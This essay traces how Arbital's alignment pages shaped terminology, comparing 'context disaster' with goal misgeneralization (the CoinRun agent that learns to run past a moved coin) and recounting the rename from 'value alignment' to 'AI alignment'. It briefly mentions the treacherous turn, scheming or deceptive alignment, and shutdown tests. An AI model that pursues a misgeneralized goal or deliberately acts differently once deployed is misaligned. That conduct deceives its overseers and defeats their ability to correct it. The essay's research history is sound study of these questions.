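In *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team treats "misgeneralization" as the newer name for a context disaster, but the two concepts only partly match. The team accurately summarizes the Arbital page as covering whether alignment properties that hold in one context also hold in another, such as deployment with a much smarter AI.

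The usual technical term is "goal misgeneralization". In a well-known experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to collect the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues stressed in another 2022 paper that this can happen even if the developers specify the right goal.

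Yudkowsky described almost the same mechanism. One of his examples of "more possibilities" is an AI that learns a complicated rule that fits only the options it encountered during training. "Misgeneralization" is a good replacement for this case.

"Goal misgeneralization" is a poor description of a smile machine whose programmers told it to maximize smiles, because that machine correctly pursues the goal they gave it, and the goal was wrong from the beginning. The term also doesn't fit the treacherous turn very well, because the AI behaves differently on purpose. People now usually call that "scheming" or "deceptive alignment". The CoinRun agent is not a context disaster in Yudkowsky's sense, since it did not become more capable or gain new options between training and testing.

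The new term probably succeeded because machine-learning researchers already talked about generalization and could study it with small agents. "Context disaster" covered several problems that need different experiments, and nobody in 2016 had an AI that could demonstrate the worst of them.

### How "value alignment" became "AI alignment"

Arbital opened its alignment domain under the name "Value Alignment Theory". By January 2017, when Yudkowsky last revised the front page, its title was "AI alignment". Some pages kept the older phrase, including Yudkowsky's pages on foreseeable difficulties and unbounded analysis. In Arbital's list of pages by likes, the front page has the new title, but Yudkowsky's entry still describes him as a cofounder of "the field of value alignment theory".

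The shorter term "alignment" was already in use outside Arbital. MIRI titled its 2014 research agenda "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests". Soares posted "Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory" to LessWrong on 31 December 2015 (archived on GreaterWrong), around the time Arbital launched with "value" still in the domain's name. In 2016, MIRI published "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", and Yudkowsky gave a talk called "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start". The AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, made the name even more familiar.

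Arbital followed a change that MIRI was making in several places at once. Its front page gave Yudkowsky's reasons for preferring "alignment" to "control" or "safety", but this does not show that others adopted the word because they read it there. Dropping "value" also suited his growing interest in task AGI, because an AI that paints one car and stops does not need to share all its makers' values.

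### Readers and citations

The direct evidence that people read Arbital is weak. A commenter who looked for links to Arbital in LessWrong's posts in 2017 found none. In 2025, the LessWrong team thought most of the pages had been read less widely than their quality deserved, perhaps because the platform never took off.

Neither judgement settles how influential the pages were. The commenter searched only one site, while Yudkowsky was still adding pages, and so missed any later links. The LessWrong team had just imported the pages and wanted people to read them, so it had a reason to present them as neglected. But the team also knew which ideas its readers tended to discuss, and its view is consistent with how rarely people use most of the terms Arbital introduced.

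Citations in research papers would be a better test, but they are hard to count. One way to count them would be to search the full text of papers on arXiv, the main repository for machine learning papers, for "arbital.com", then combine different versions of the same paper and separate citations of the alignment pages from citations of the mathematics guides. The search would also need to include the mirrors and, for papers since February 2025, the copies on LessWrong.

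Even a careful count of citations could be misleading, because a passing footnote would count as much as a paper that builds on one of the pages, and anyone who learned a term from a blog post would be left out. Some people have also used Arbital but couldn't link to it. In an argument about recent shutdown tests, one critic of MIRI quoted an Arbital page on strategic awareness and apologized for the missing link, because the site seemed largely broken.

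Individual cases are more informative than a total. Thomas and Kwa's work on heavy-tailed errors took up a question Yudkowsky had left open on the Goodhart page, so Arbital led directly to mathematical research. Bensinger thought the "pivotal act" page worth correcting four years after the project had ended, and his edit is evidence of another kind of influence.

### What the site itself caused

Arbital was probably the least effective of the several ways Yudkowsky had to reach people in these years. The terms that spread furthest all appeared elsewhere too. Bostrom's terms were in a popular book, corrigibility was in a paper, and "pivotal act" spread mainly after MIRI published its conversations in 2021. Terms that depended on Arbital, such as "edge instantiation" and "context disaster", mostly remained uncommon or were replaced by other names.

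Arbital may have made a difference despite this pattern. Yudkowsky and his colleagues may have written papers about the ideas they considered most important, in which case those ideas would probably have spread anyway. People could also have absorbed an idea from Arbital and later renamed it. But similar ideas were available elsewhere. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed distributional shift, where a system encounters situations unlike its training data, as one of its five main problems. Researchers could have arrived at goal misgeneralization from there without reading about context disasters.

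Arbital's clearest effect was on what Yudkowsky wrote. He might have written about the same ideas without the site, as he had for years on LessWrong, but probably as essays. Separate pages gave people a fixed place to find a definition, so in 2022 Arnold could send readers to the page on pivotal acts.

The pages could also clarify terms people already knew. The person who featured the reading list in 2025 was familiar with the orthogonality thesis and corrigibility, but found that Arbital's explanations made both ideas crisper.
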